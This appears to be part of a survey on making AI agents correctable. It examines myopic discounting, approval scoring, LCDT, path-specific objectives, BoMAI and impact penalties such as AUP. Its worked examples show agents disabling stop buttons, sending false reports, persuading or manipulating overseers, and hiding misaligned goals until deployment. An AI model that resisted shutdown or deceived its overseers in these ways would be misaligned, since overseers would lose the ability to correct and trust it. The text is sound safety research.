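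An agent with a discount factor of 0 never accepts a loss now for a gain later, so it doesn't meet the patience condition and the theorem doesn't apply to it. It may still interfere with the button for another reason, because Thornley's theorems give only sufficient conditions for interference.

Thornley also doubts that a completely impatient agent would be useful. A new step begins each time the agent acts, so steps are usually short, and an agent that cared about only one of them would seem to us to be "flailing wildly". He finds partial impatience more promising, but only if interfering with the button always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

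### When everything happens in one step

The limited guarantee fails if the agent can both disable the button and finish the task in one step, and the overseers might press the button during that step. The agent then compares 9 with 5 and disables the button, even though its discount factor is still 0.

Abram Demski raised an objection to relying on a short horizon in the discussion of *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019), a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Demski imagined a system with a one-second horizon that uses up all the world's resources in the first half second because this helps it in the second half. Its designers would have to make the horizon too short for anything like that, and Demski asked how short would be short enough.

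*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* rejects defining myopia by a fixed time limit because nobody seems to have a good answer to how long the limit should be. If it is too short, the system can't do much, and if it is too long, the system can plan to deceive people within it. Measuring a step by clock time may also be misleading, because a single action can start a program that runs for hours. If the system's reward for that action depends on what the program achieves, the step effectively lasts for hours too.

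Very short steps remove the reason to disable the button. If a step lasts half a second and nobody can react that fast, the probability of a press during the step is close to 0, so the agent gains nothing by preventing one. But the overseers are then also too slow to stop whatever the agent does during that step.

An agent may also act far-sightedly if it doesn't know which step it is at. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) describes an agent that can press a button for an immediate reward of 1, but doing so reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. A myopic agent presses the button if it knows it is at an early step, but not if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is past step 1,000, because it may then be one of the agents that lose reward.

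The same uncertainty can bring back the incentive to disable a stop button. Suppose an agent can't tell whether it is at the step where it could disable the button or at the later step where the payment arrives, assigns each a probability of 1/2, and assumes it would make the same choice whenever it was in this position. Disabling the button gives a reward of −1 at the first step and 10 at the later one, for an expected reward of 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 10 = 4.5. Working normally gives 0 and then 5, for an expected reward of 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 5 = 2.5. The agent therefore disables the button even though it maximizes only the current step's reward.

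An agent that knows which step it is in may reason in a similar way. It might expect its earlier versions to have reasoned as it does, and conclude that if it makes a sacrifice for later versions, earlier ones probably made one for it. *Open Problems with Myopia* proposes a deliberately "dumb" decision rule, under which the agent never makes such sacrifices and always assumes it knows which step it is in. Standard causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause, meets some of these requirements. But an agent that follows it may rewrite itself to follow a different rule if that would produce better results.

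### Scoring actions by their long-term value

Any sequence of actions is optimal for some myopic goal. For example, a designer could reward an agent at every step in which it sabotages its stop button. Knowing that an agent is myopic is therefore never enough to guarantee that it is safe, as *Open Problems with Myopia* concludes. Nobody would choose the goal in this example, but in 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave an argument that applies to goals people might well choose.

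A myopic agent is useful on a long task only if an overseer scores each action for its later effects as the agent takes it. Let *M*(*s*, *a*) be the overseer's approval of action *a* in state *s*. An agent with a discount factor of 0 takes the action with the highest *M*(*s*, *a*).

Ngo compared this agent with a far-sighted one. A far-sighted agent can choose its actions with an optimal action-value function, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action *a* now and acts optimally afterwards. This function satisfies

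*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *s*′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action, *a*′. Now define a reward from the approval scores:

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *M*(*s*′, *a*′).

Substituting *M* for *Q* on the right-hand side of the first equation cancels the two terms containing γ and leaves *M*(*s*, *a*), so *M* satisfies the equation. When γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded, the equation has only one bounded solution, so *M* is the optimal action-value function for this reward. A far-sighted agent with reward *R* and a myopic agent with approval *M* therefore choose the same actions.

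In the stop-button example, an overseer who scores actions by their long-term value gives 5 to working normally and 9 to disabling the button. At the next step, carrying on is worth 5 if the button still works and 10 if it doesn't. The task ends after a fixed number of steps, so γ can be 1. Ngo's formula then gives a reward of 5 − 5 = 0 for working normally and 9 − 10 = −1 for disabling the button, which are the rewards in the original example. A myopic agent leaves the button alone when given these rewards, but disables it when given the overseer's scores.

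The equivalence shows that the discount factor gives no protection if the overseer's scores already include the benefits of getting around a shutdown. It doesn't show that most approval scores lead to sabotage, because even random scores are the optimal action-values of some reward function, and an agent that follows them isn't usually trying to gain power.

### Whether overseers would approve

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that overseers wouldn't score actions in this way. Small errors in a reward function can make a disastrous strategy score highest, but he thought small errors in approval rarely would, because a person who sees an agent trying to seize control will disapprove. One of his examples was an agent in a boat-racing game that scored points by driving in circles, which a person judging each move wouldn't have approved of.

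Shah's reply identifies a real advantage of combining approval with myopia. Suppose the overseers subtract 4.5 from a far-sighted agent's score for disabling the button. Disabling it is then worth 4.5 instead of 9, so the agent works normally for 5. But if the task were worth 100 instead of 10, the agent would disable the button despite the penalty, because it would get 100 − 1 − 4.5 = 94.5, compared with the 50 it would expect from working normally. A myopic agent that receives low approval for disabling the button can't make up for it with later rewards. The overseers still have to recognize the interference when they score it, but they don't have to work out how large a penalty would outweigh everything the agent could gain.

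Ngo doubted that overseers could keep this up while training a capable agent. Suppose an overseer wants berries and approves of actions expected to produce more of them. Gathering resources and staying switched on both help produce more berries, so the overseer may approve of both. An overseer alert enough to disapprove of unauthorized power-seeking could also write a penalty for it into an ordinary reward function.

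Predicting consequences can also expose the overseer to manipulation. In an example of Ngo's, a myopic agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, which contains propaganda in favour of AI. If the prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda may persuade the overseer, who then gives the first paragraph a higher score. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a trade-off using a version of this example. An overseer who doesn't see the propaganda is safer from it but worse at judging what the novel will do.

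Shah and Ngo disagreed mainly about whether people can judge an action without estimating how good its consequences will be. Shah thought they usually do, by relying on habits and rules. For example, most people reject killing one person to provide organs for five others, probably without adding up the results. Ngo thought this wouldn't work for tasks where the agent has to find strategies its overseers don't know. To train AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, with approval alone, someone would have needed to understand the merits of each move in advance.

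Shah accepted that anyone training an agent more capable than its overseer would probably have to judge it by the consequences of its actions. He hoped to avoid that situation by giving overseers AI assistance, so that together they would remain more capable than the agent. His defence of myopic approval therefore depends on overseers recognizing obstruction as well as on the agent's discount factor.

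Overseers can also wait to see what an agent's actions lead to before scoring each one. This makes the scores more accurate, but the agent can then earn higher scores through a series of actions that eventually misleads the overseers. In MONA, a method that Google DeepMind researchers later tested on language models, overseers score each action by the long-term effects they expect it to have, but training doesn't reinforce the action for its later results.

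### Imitation and deception

Hubinger argued that imitation avoids Ngo's objection. When an agent is scored on how closely its action matches what the overseer would have done, nobody has to judge the action's effects, so the agent gains nothing by persuading the overseer that those effects will be good. Ngo accepted this as a reasonable exception, although he didn't expect imitation to compete with other ways of training capable systems.

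Myopia helps prevent a system in this kind of training from making its own task easier. In the discussion with Demski, Hubinger considered a system trained to predict what a person would do with the system's help. A far-sighted version might give the person blank answers, because a person without help is easier to predict. A myopic version would match the person as closely as it could each time, without trying to make later predictions easier.

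One objection is that a good imitation of a far-sighted person will also make far-sighted plans. Hubinger agreed that a capable imitator would have to understand long-term planning, but claimed that a myopic one wouldn't deceive people unless the person it imitated would. Its correctability would therefore come largely from that person. If a human worker would leave the stop button alone, an accurate imitation would too.

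Myopia doesn't prevent an agent from imitating people inaccurately, and an inaccurate imitation might be dangerous. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that sees someone buy paperclips, concludes that people acquire paperclips, and converts the universe into paperclips.

Hubinger's main hope for myopia was that it would prevent deception aimed at later gains. An agent with the wrong goal might behave well in training so that its developers deploy it. In a simplified version of a problem from *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, an agent can either misbehave during training, which gains 1 and ends the run, or wait and misbehave after deployment, which gains 4. A far-sighted agent waits, but a myopic agent takes the 1 immediately, and its developers can see that its goal is wrong.

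A myopic agent wouldn't hide its faults to gain something later, which would help overseers stay vigilant, one of the conditions in Carey and Everitt's definition. But it could still deceive them for a reward in the current step, and uncertainty about whether it was in training or deployment could lead it to behave well for the wrong reasons.

### What myopic training produces

These arguments mostly concern an agent whose goal is myopic, but myopic training can produce an agent that plans far ahead. In the simplest learning algorithms, myopic training on an overseer's long-term scores leads to the same action-values as ordinary training on the underlying rewards, so the same planning helps an agent succeed under both.

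A trained system can plan further ahead than the period over which training rewarded it. Similarly, a ten-year-old can plan a 30-year career without having had any experience that lasted nearly that long.

Selection between systems can also favour long-term effects even when each system's training doesn't. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) used a simulation of this by David Krueger and colleagues. Several recommendation systems learn to predict which articles users will click on, and the best systems periodically replace the worst. This favours systems that attract predictable users and make their tastes more predictable, although each prediction earns its reward immediately. A developer who kept whichever version of a product had done best over a month would apply a similar pressure.

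Ngo saw one way myopic training might be safer. If an agent could tamper with the training process and raise its score at certain steps, ordinary training would reinforce the earlier actions that led to those steps, but myopic training would reinforce only the tampering. He thought this would matter little in practice, because an agent was unlikely to discover such a difficult form of tampering by accident, and one that tampered on purpose would already have the kind of goal developers were trying to avoid.

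Hubinger warned that without some guarantee of myopia, a capable model might only appear myopic. Behavioural tests can't rule this out unless they cover every possible input, so he wanted properties that people could verify by inspecting a model's internals. But no one had a precise account of what to look for, and in 2021 *Open Problems with Myopia* said it was still unclear what myopic reasoning was.

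### Ignoring people's decisions

Some designs ignore certain kinds of effects instead of everything beyond the current step. An agent using LCDT ("lonely" causal decision theory) chooses as if its action couldn't influence other agents' decisions or its own later ones. Before choosing, it takes its model of what causes what and cuts the last link in every path from the action to one of those decisions. It then uses a fixed guess about what each of those decisions will be.

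In the stop-button example, an LCDT agent expects a press with probability 1/2 whatever it does. Suppose talking its overseers out of pressing the button would lower its payoff by 1. It values this at 5 − 1 = 4, which is less than the 5 it expects if it doesn't try, so it doesn't try. But the agent counts the full effect of cutting the button's wire, because no one's decision comes between cutting the wire and the machine staying on. If it expects to go on working afterwards, cutting the wire is worth 9, so it cuts the wire.

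LCDT can therefore remove the incentive to persuade or deceive overseers without removing the incentive to sabotage their equipment. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* acknowledges that long-term plans remain possible when an action can produce its result without going through another agent. LCDT also needs a world model that correctly identifies agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of mechanical parts, LCDT does not cut the causal link from the AI's action to that person, and the AI may deceive them.

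The restriction also limits what the agent can do. An LCDT agent sees no point in asking someone to open a door, or in earning a person's approval when its reward comes from that person's judgement. The post therefore proposes using LCDT mainly for systems that simulate other people or processes, which don't need to influence anyone.

### Holding part of the world fixed

Farquhar and colleagues let designers choose which effects an agent ignores. The designers label part of the world as "delicate", meaning that deliberate action could easily damage it and that it is hard to write a suitable reward for it. The agent then scores each action by the reward it would get if the delicate part developed as it would have under a default action. In symbols, the score for action *a* is

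*U*(*a*, *Z*_{*ā*}),

where *ā* is the default action and *Z*_{*ā*} is the delicate part of the world as it would have been after that action. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent trained on this score has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate part. It has no reason to use that part of the world as a means to its goal.

In the paper's example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but someone is standing in the way, and the robot could push them into a river. An ordinary maximizer pushes the person and takes the short route. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the robot scores every plan as if the person were still on the path. The short route then scores 0, so the robot takes the long one.

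The same method works on the stop button if the designers label the button as delicate and make working normally the default. The agent scores each option as if the button still worked, so working normally is worth 5 and disabling the button is worth 5 − 1 = 4. The agent therefore leaves the button alone. It can still be as far-sighted about everything else as its designers like, which avoids the main drawback of a discount factor of 0.

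The method requires designers to label everything that matters, which might include the button's wiring, the people watching it and their beliefs about the agent. They also have to be able to work out what would have happened under the default action. Experiments generally can't reveal this beyond a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues propose calculating it in a simulation.

The third assumption is that the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. In the recommendation simulation, Farquhar and colleagues labelled users' preferences as delicate. The preferences then changed more slowly, with little loss of accuracy, but they still changed because users came to like whatever the system showed them. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat. An agent with no incentive to change its overseers' judgement could also change it by accident.

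The robot also takes advantage of accidents. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short route. If a stop button broke by itself, this kind of agent could keep working without giving the overseers another way to stop it.

### Confining the agent to an episode

BoMAI, the boxed myopic agent, tries to maximize only the reward from its current episode, so power outside its sealed room should be useless to it. It prints text on a screen, and a human operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0.

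This arrangement doesn't by itself ensure that the agent believes outside power is useless. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* points out that the computer stores the rewards in memory that someone could later change. An agent might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that eventually alters those records. If nobody has ever altered them, the agent can't learn from past experience whether its goal is the reward the operator gave or the number the computer stores.

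The proposed solution is to make BoMAI favour models in which the outside world stands still during an episode. An agent that uses such a model expects to gain nothing by changing the outside world. The guarantee holds only after enough learning, and only under a formal assumption about which models the agent will come to favour. The agent must also start with the true description of the world among the possibilities it considers. The design would therefore need far too much computation to run, since it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

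The theorem in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* establishes that the agent is indifferent to power outside the room, but only "in the limit". Inside the room, the agent still has a reason to avoid being stopped. Each remaining step could give it a reward of up to 1, so if the operator opens the door with 40 steps left, it might lose 40 in reward. It can't hold the door shut, but it can print text that persuades the operator to stay or to give higher rewards. Once the episode is over, it has no reason to oppose changes to its program. Overseers can therefore correct it between episodes if the room is secure and the agent has not manipulated the operator into doing otherwise.

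### The checklist

An agent with a discount factor of 0 and no other safeguards can fail all five tests of correctability.

**Obedience.** A myopic agent stops when asked only if stopping gives it at least as much reward in that step as any other action. Designers can choose a reward that ensures this, but the request also has to reach the agent. If cutting through the stop button's cable increases a robot's reward in the current step by 0.1, the robot cuts it, even though it isn't trying to avoid being stopped.

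**Vigilance.** The agent has no reason to hide a fault for the sake of later rewards, but it also has no reason to report one if writing the report would lower its current reward by 0.1. An agent that maximizes approval has an immediate reason to influence the person whose approval it seeks. *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses an extreme case, in which the agent alters its overseer's brain chemistry. One remedy is to have the overseer judge an action separately from what the agent actually does, so that taking the action can't affect its score. But the overseer needs information to judge an action, and that information can be misleading.

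A myopic agent doesn't count later harm against an action. It would take an action that earned an extra 0.1 reward now even if that action left a city dependent on the agent for electricity, so that shutting the agent down at the next step would be a disaster.

Suppose the button has already broken. Repairing it would score −1 for the agent and doing nothing would score 0, so the agent leaves it broken. The same calculation stops the agent from disabling a working button.

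**Subagents.** The agent has no reason to ensure that a program it starts will stop later. If adding a stop function lowers the current step's reward by 0.1, the agent leaves it out. The program also doesn't have to be myopic. Starting a far-sighted program might be the quickest way to earn a reward in the current step, and that program would have the usual reasons to resist being stopped.

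## Impact penalties: theorems, arguments and counterexamples

A myopic agent leaves its stop button alone because it ignores the reward that a later shutdown would take away. A low-impact agent can count that reward in full, but it also subtracts a penalty for disabling the button. In the stop-button example, disabling is worth 9 and working normally is worth 5, so any penalty above 4 changes the agent's choice. An impact penalty is meant to penalize disabling the button even though its definition doesn't mention buttons. Whether it does depends on what the penalty measures, what it compares the agent's effects with, and how much weight it has.

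### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an impact penalty by its baseline and its measure of difference. At each step the agent receives

*r* − λ*d*(*s*; *s*′),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* is the difference between them, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Researchers have mostly used three baselines:

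- starting state: the world as it was when the agent began
- inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began
- stepwise inaction: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action

The starting state is the simplest baseline, but it gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. The inaction baseline removes this reason, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

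Using inaction as the baseline causes a different problem. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase keeps adding to the penalty. The agent can avoid further penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

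*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which penalizes the agent for each change once, when it makes the change, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later. This baseline needs a forecast, because some effects take time. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will drop it off the end, the vase is still whole one step later. When the vase does break, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent avoids the penalty. Designers therefore compare forecasts of how the world would develop after the action and after doing nothing, assuming in both cases that the agent then stays inactive.

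### Measuring the difference

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) want a penalty that would restrain even a very powerful system with a crude goal such as making paperclips. They measure impact against a baseline world in which the system never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

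One of their measures describes the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. It compares the probability of each combination of values with the system on and with it off. They hoped that no system could gain great power without disturbing some of these facts. Another measure depends on how much evidence an ideal observer would need, perhaps 50 years later, to tell whether the system had ever run.

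Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, measures how many options the agent has closed off. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and smaller the more steps it needs. The difference between the current state and the baseline is

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*n*) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

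where the sum runs over all *n* states *x*. If an agent could have reached any of four states and its action cuts it off from one of them, the difference is 1/4. An agent that pushes a box into a corner, where it is stuck, therefore pays more than one that pushes it to a place from which it can move it again. States that become easier to reach don't affect the total.

AUP replaces states with goals. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Let *Q*_*i*(*s*, *a*) be the most the agent could achieve of auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

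Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*_*i*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*_*i*(*s*, ∅)|,

and the agent maximizes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*).

Scale(*s*) is usually the sum of the *Q*_*i*(*s*, ∅), so that the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The auxiliary goals don't have to include what people want. Turner and colleagues reason that many goals depend on the same things. For example, a robot that breaks a factory's equipment can no longer make any of the products that need it. They conclude that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the right one once its designers have corrected its reward.

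*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar measure from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. The agent gets an extra reward for each task it could still do next. If it needs *n* steps to complete a future task, and an agent that had done nothing would need *n*′, the reward for that task is γ^max(*n*, *n*′). With γ = 0.9 and *n*′ = 3, an agent that needs five steps gets 0.59, and one that needs three or fewer gets 0.73. The agent has no reason to make future tasks easier than they would have been by default, so it leaves the sushi alone. In a world without chance events, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

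### Why AUP discourages disabling the button

AUP penalizes gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains to keep the agent correctable, though nobody minds an agent becoming better at the right goal. An agent that has been shut down can't achieve anything, so avoiding an expected shutdown raises its ability to achieve almost any goal. If gains are penalized as much as losses, avoiding shutdown incurs a large penalty.

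To see this in the stop-button example, add one auxiliary goal that is worth 10 if the agent keeps running and 0 if someone stops it. If the agent does nothing about the button, there is a probability of 1/2 that someone will press it, so the attainable value of the auxiliary goal is 5. Disabling the button raises it to 10, a change of 5. Leaving out the division by Scale, and assuming that ordinary work doesn't affect the auxiliary goal, the options are worth:

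- working normally: 5
- disabling the button, then working: 9 − 5λ

The agent disables the button exactly when 9 − 5λ > 5, or λ < 0.8. Dividing the penalty by Scale, which is 5 here, raises the threshold to 4, but whether the agent leaves the button alone still depends on the weight λ.

More generally, let the task be worth *V* and the auxiliary goal *A*, let *p* be the probability of a press, and let *c* be the cost of disabling the button. Without the scaling, the agent disables the button when

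λ < (*V* − *c*/*p*)/*A*.

The right-hand side is never more than *V*/*A*, so a weight of *V*/*A* or higher protects the button however likely a press is and however easy the button is to disable. To use this guarantee, designers must know how much the task is worth compared with the auxiliary goal. If the task were worth 100 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 0.8 to 9.8, so a weight that worked on small tasks could fail on a large one.

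A very high penalty weight can stop an agent from doing useful work, because useful work also changes what the agent can do. In most of Turner and colleagues' simulated worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the run, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. With the scaling, finishing the task is worth 1 − λ, so an agent with a weight λ above 1 never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already considered this method and thought it unsafe, because designers might lower the weight a million times with no result, and the next reduction might take the system straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

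The calculation also assumes that this is the agent's last chance to disable the button. Attainable value is what the agent could get by pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as possible, which can include disabling the button later. Suppose the agent could safely wait one step before disabling it, and the delay didn't reduce the value of the auxiliary goal. The attainable value would then be 10 whether the agent disabled the button now or did nothing for one step, so the penalty for disabling it now would be 0 at any weight.

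Turner and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent has two steps to disable its off-switch and the auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. At a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250, but the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1. They propose comparing the effects of disabling the switch and leaving it alone after a long enough wait, when the agent would be running in the first case and off in the second. To do this, the agent needs a model that predicts the shutdown correctly.

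### Versions that protect the agent

Small changes to the penalty remove this protection. If it counts only losses, disabling the button adds no penalty, because raising the attainable value from 5 to 10 isn't a loss. The agent then compares 9 with 5 and disables the button, whatever the penalty's weight. Relative reachability counts only losses, and both groups found in simulation that an agent with that penalty can disable its off-switch. The agent might still be penalized for destroying the switch, since it can no longer return to states where the switch works, but it isn't penalized for staying on. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains as well can stop the agent from making changes that people would welcome.

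An impact penalty measured against the starting state can count shutdown as an impact. Suppose nobody was considering a shutdown when the agent began, so the auxiliary goal was worth 10. A fault then appears, and the probability that someone presses the button rises to 1/2. If the agent leaves the button alone, the attainable value of the auxiliary goal is 5 lower than at the start. If it disables the button, the value is still 10. Working normally is then worth 5 − 5λ, where λ is the penalty weight, and disabling the button is worth 9, so raising λ strengthens the agent's reason to disable it. A measure that also counts a ruined button as an irreversible change would give the agent a reason not to disable it. Simulations by the two groups gave different results for this baseline.

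Inaction baselines depend on what other agents would do. Suppose two agents would each disable a shared stop button if the other didn't. If either does nothing, the other disables the button, and the attainable value is 10. Disabling the button therefore changes nothing relative to the baseline, so neither agent receives a penalty, even though the overseers can no longer use the button.

### Undoing earlier effects

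Offsetting is sometimes desirable. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper describes an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase is forecast to break if the agent does nothing more. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer the inaction baseline, which gives the agent a continuing reason to close it.

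The same difficulty arises if a repair robot has to disconnect its own stop button for a minute to reach a pipe. People would want it to reconnect the button afterwards. Under AUP with stepwise inaction, however, the disconnected button has become the default. Reconnecting it would lower the attainable value from 10 to 5, so the robot would incur a penalty of 5λ. An inaction baseline would give the robot a reason to reconnect the button, but also to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

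To keep useful offsetting without the harmful kind, Krakovna and colleagues suggested rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that it loses reward if it undoes its work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, objected that this gives the agent a new reason to prevent shutdown, because it would stop receiving reward for the completed task. An agent rewarded only once would not have this reason after finishing. They concluded that offsetting was still unsolved.

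### Can impact be defined without human values?

Impact penalties are attractive partly because they seem to avoid having to describe what people value. Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed several such measures, came to doubt that they could avoid it. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, he imagines researchers who announce a low-impact AI with only four possible outputs. Three turn on coloured lights, but the researchers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war.

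Nearly everyone would say that starting a war has a larger impact than shining a yellow light in a particular room for an hour. But a utility function could rank the yellow light as the worst possible outcome, and under that function starting the war is the low-impact choice. A measure that treats all utility functions alike has to include this one. Every action also has irreversible effects that spread outwards forever, so designers have to decide which effects are important. People care about preserving a vase but not the air currents around it, and physics alone doesn't explain why. Armstrong thinks that corrigibility needs the same kind of choice.

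People with very different moral and political views agree about the vase and the air currents, so he thinks the part of human values that a low-impact agent needs should be easier to specify than the whole. He therefore doesn't conclude that designers must first solve ethics, but his own failed attempts had convinced him that specifying even this part was much harder than finding the right formula.

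One reply was that people often solve problems that have no fully general solution. Programming-language researchers, for example, get good results on tasks that are impossible in the worst case. A capable AI might form concepts in which the yellow-light function looks as unreasonable as it does to people. On this view, only someone who wants extreme confidence, such as less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, needs a fully explicit definition. Armstrong answered that ruling out unreasonable utility functions was the work he was asking for.

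Another reply was that Armstrong framed the argument incorrectly, because AUP measures impact on attainable utility, not on utility itself. A nuclear war would greatly reduce an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, while a yellow light would matter to very few. The war therefore has the larger average impact across many goals, each with a limited range of values, even if the yellow-light function is one of them. This answers Armstrong's example, but it depends on the choice of goals and limits. Lindner and colleagues also think existing measures still need some notion of value to tell good effects from bad or neutral ones. For example, it is wrong for an agent to cause a hurricane, but not to change tomorrow's weather by moving about.

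Armstrong's objection seems weaker if the aim is only to keep a stop button working. Shutdown leaves the agent unable to pursue almost any goal, so designers can penalize avoiding shutdown without knowing which goals people care about. They could even use a single auxiliary goal that rewards the agent for being on. The objection is much stronger when the question is whether stopping the agent would hurt anyone.

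### Theorems about impact penalties

The published proofs establish less than the arguments suggest. Krakovna and colleagues proved in 2020 that in a world without chance events, the future-task reward never gives an agent that has no task a reason to depart from its baseline. Such an agent would leave a stop button alone, but the result doesn't cover an agent that could gain 10 from a task by disabling the button. The main theorem in *Conservative Agency* shows that a standard learning method settles on stable values for the AUP reward. It doesn't show that the resulting agent accepts correction. For that claim, Turner and colleagues rely on the argument about gains in ability and on simulations.

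Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says that the dissertation offers no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still call a formal definition of low impact elusive.

Measuring what people can achieve, instead of what the agent can achieve, might be more promising. If the penalty covered every loss in the overseers' ability to pursue their possible goals, it would resemble non-obstruction, the requirement that people do at least as well with the agent running as with it shut down. Carey and Everitt prove in *Human Control* that non-obstruction is equivalent to obedience and vigilance, as long as changes in people's goals don't undermine their vigilance.

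Two differences keep that theorem from applying to impact penalties. First, a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, whereas non-obstruction has no exceptions. Second, the penalty depends on what people could achieve at best, which may be far from what they will achieve. If an agent falsely assures its overseers that all is well, they can still press the button, so the best outcome available to them hasn't changed and the agent incurs no penalty for the lie. A better measure would have to predict what people would do with the information they have. Whether such a measure can entail correctability without just restating the definition is an open question.

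### The checklist

**Obedience.** AUP can make an agent accept a shutdown that will happen unless it intervenes, but it doesn't make an agent carry out a shutdown. Suppose the button only sends a request, and the agent keeps running unless it switches itself off. The agent can attain a value of 10 on its auxiliary goal if it does nothing and 0 if it complies, so the penalty is 10λ for obeying and zero for ignoring the request. Turner and colleagues wanted agents to accept shutdown without having an incentive to shut themselves down, and the penalty discourages both avoiding and causing shutdown. Designers who rely on AUP would need a button that works without the agent's help.

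**Vigilance.** A single misleading message can end oversight while changing almost nothing else in the world. AUP does penalize such a message if the agent expects it to prevent a press, but this may not be enough to make the agent honest. Suppose the overseers always stop an agent that sends no report, stop it half the time after an honest report, and never stop it after a false one. If both kinds of report cost nothing to write, the options are worth:

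- sending nothing: 0
- sending an honest report: 5 − 5λ
- sending a false report: 10 − 10λ

The agent prefers the false report when λ is below 1 and silence when λ is above 1, and no weight makes it prefer to be honest.

Other low-impact designs do worse. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the content of a system's messages from the penalty so that the system can be useful, but they warn that the messages could then be very dangerous. Their impact measure based on later evidence could also reward secrecy, since a system could make itself harder to detect by deleting the logs that its overseers rely on.

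**Caution.** Low impact helps most with making an agent safe to stop, and Carey and Everitt suggest AUP and future-task penalties for this purpose. Suppose the world without the agent is worth *w* to people, and a difference of *d* on the impact measure lowers this value by at most *Kd*. If people stop the agent when its effects amount to at most *d*, the outcome is worth at least *w* − *Kd*, so the agent is cautious whenever *Kd* is no more than *w*. For example, with *w* = 20 and *K* = 5, the effects can be as large as 4.

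Low impact therefore entails caution if designers know *K* and can enforce a limit on *d*. But *K* depends on what people value, so Armstrong's objection applies in full. The baseline also has to be safe. An agent driving a car along a winding road will crash if it does nothing. With a stepwise inaction baseline, crashing is the default at every moment, so the penalty doesn't make the car any safer to stop. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent wouldn't even be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A baseline of inaction from the start would help if the agent began with a parked car, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it fails if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

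**Repair of safety measures.** Suppose the stop button has already broken. If the agent does nothing, the task and the auxiliary goal are each worth 10. Repairing the button lowers both the expected task reward and the value of the auxiliary goal to 5, so the agent scores at best 5 − 5λ for repairing it and 10 for doing nothing. The penalty discourages the agent from repairing a broken button as much as from breaking a working one. Telling the overseers about the fault lowers the agent's score by the same amount if they would then repair it.

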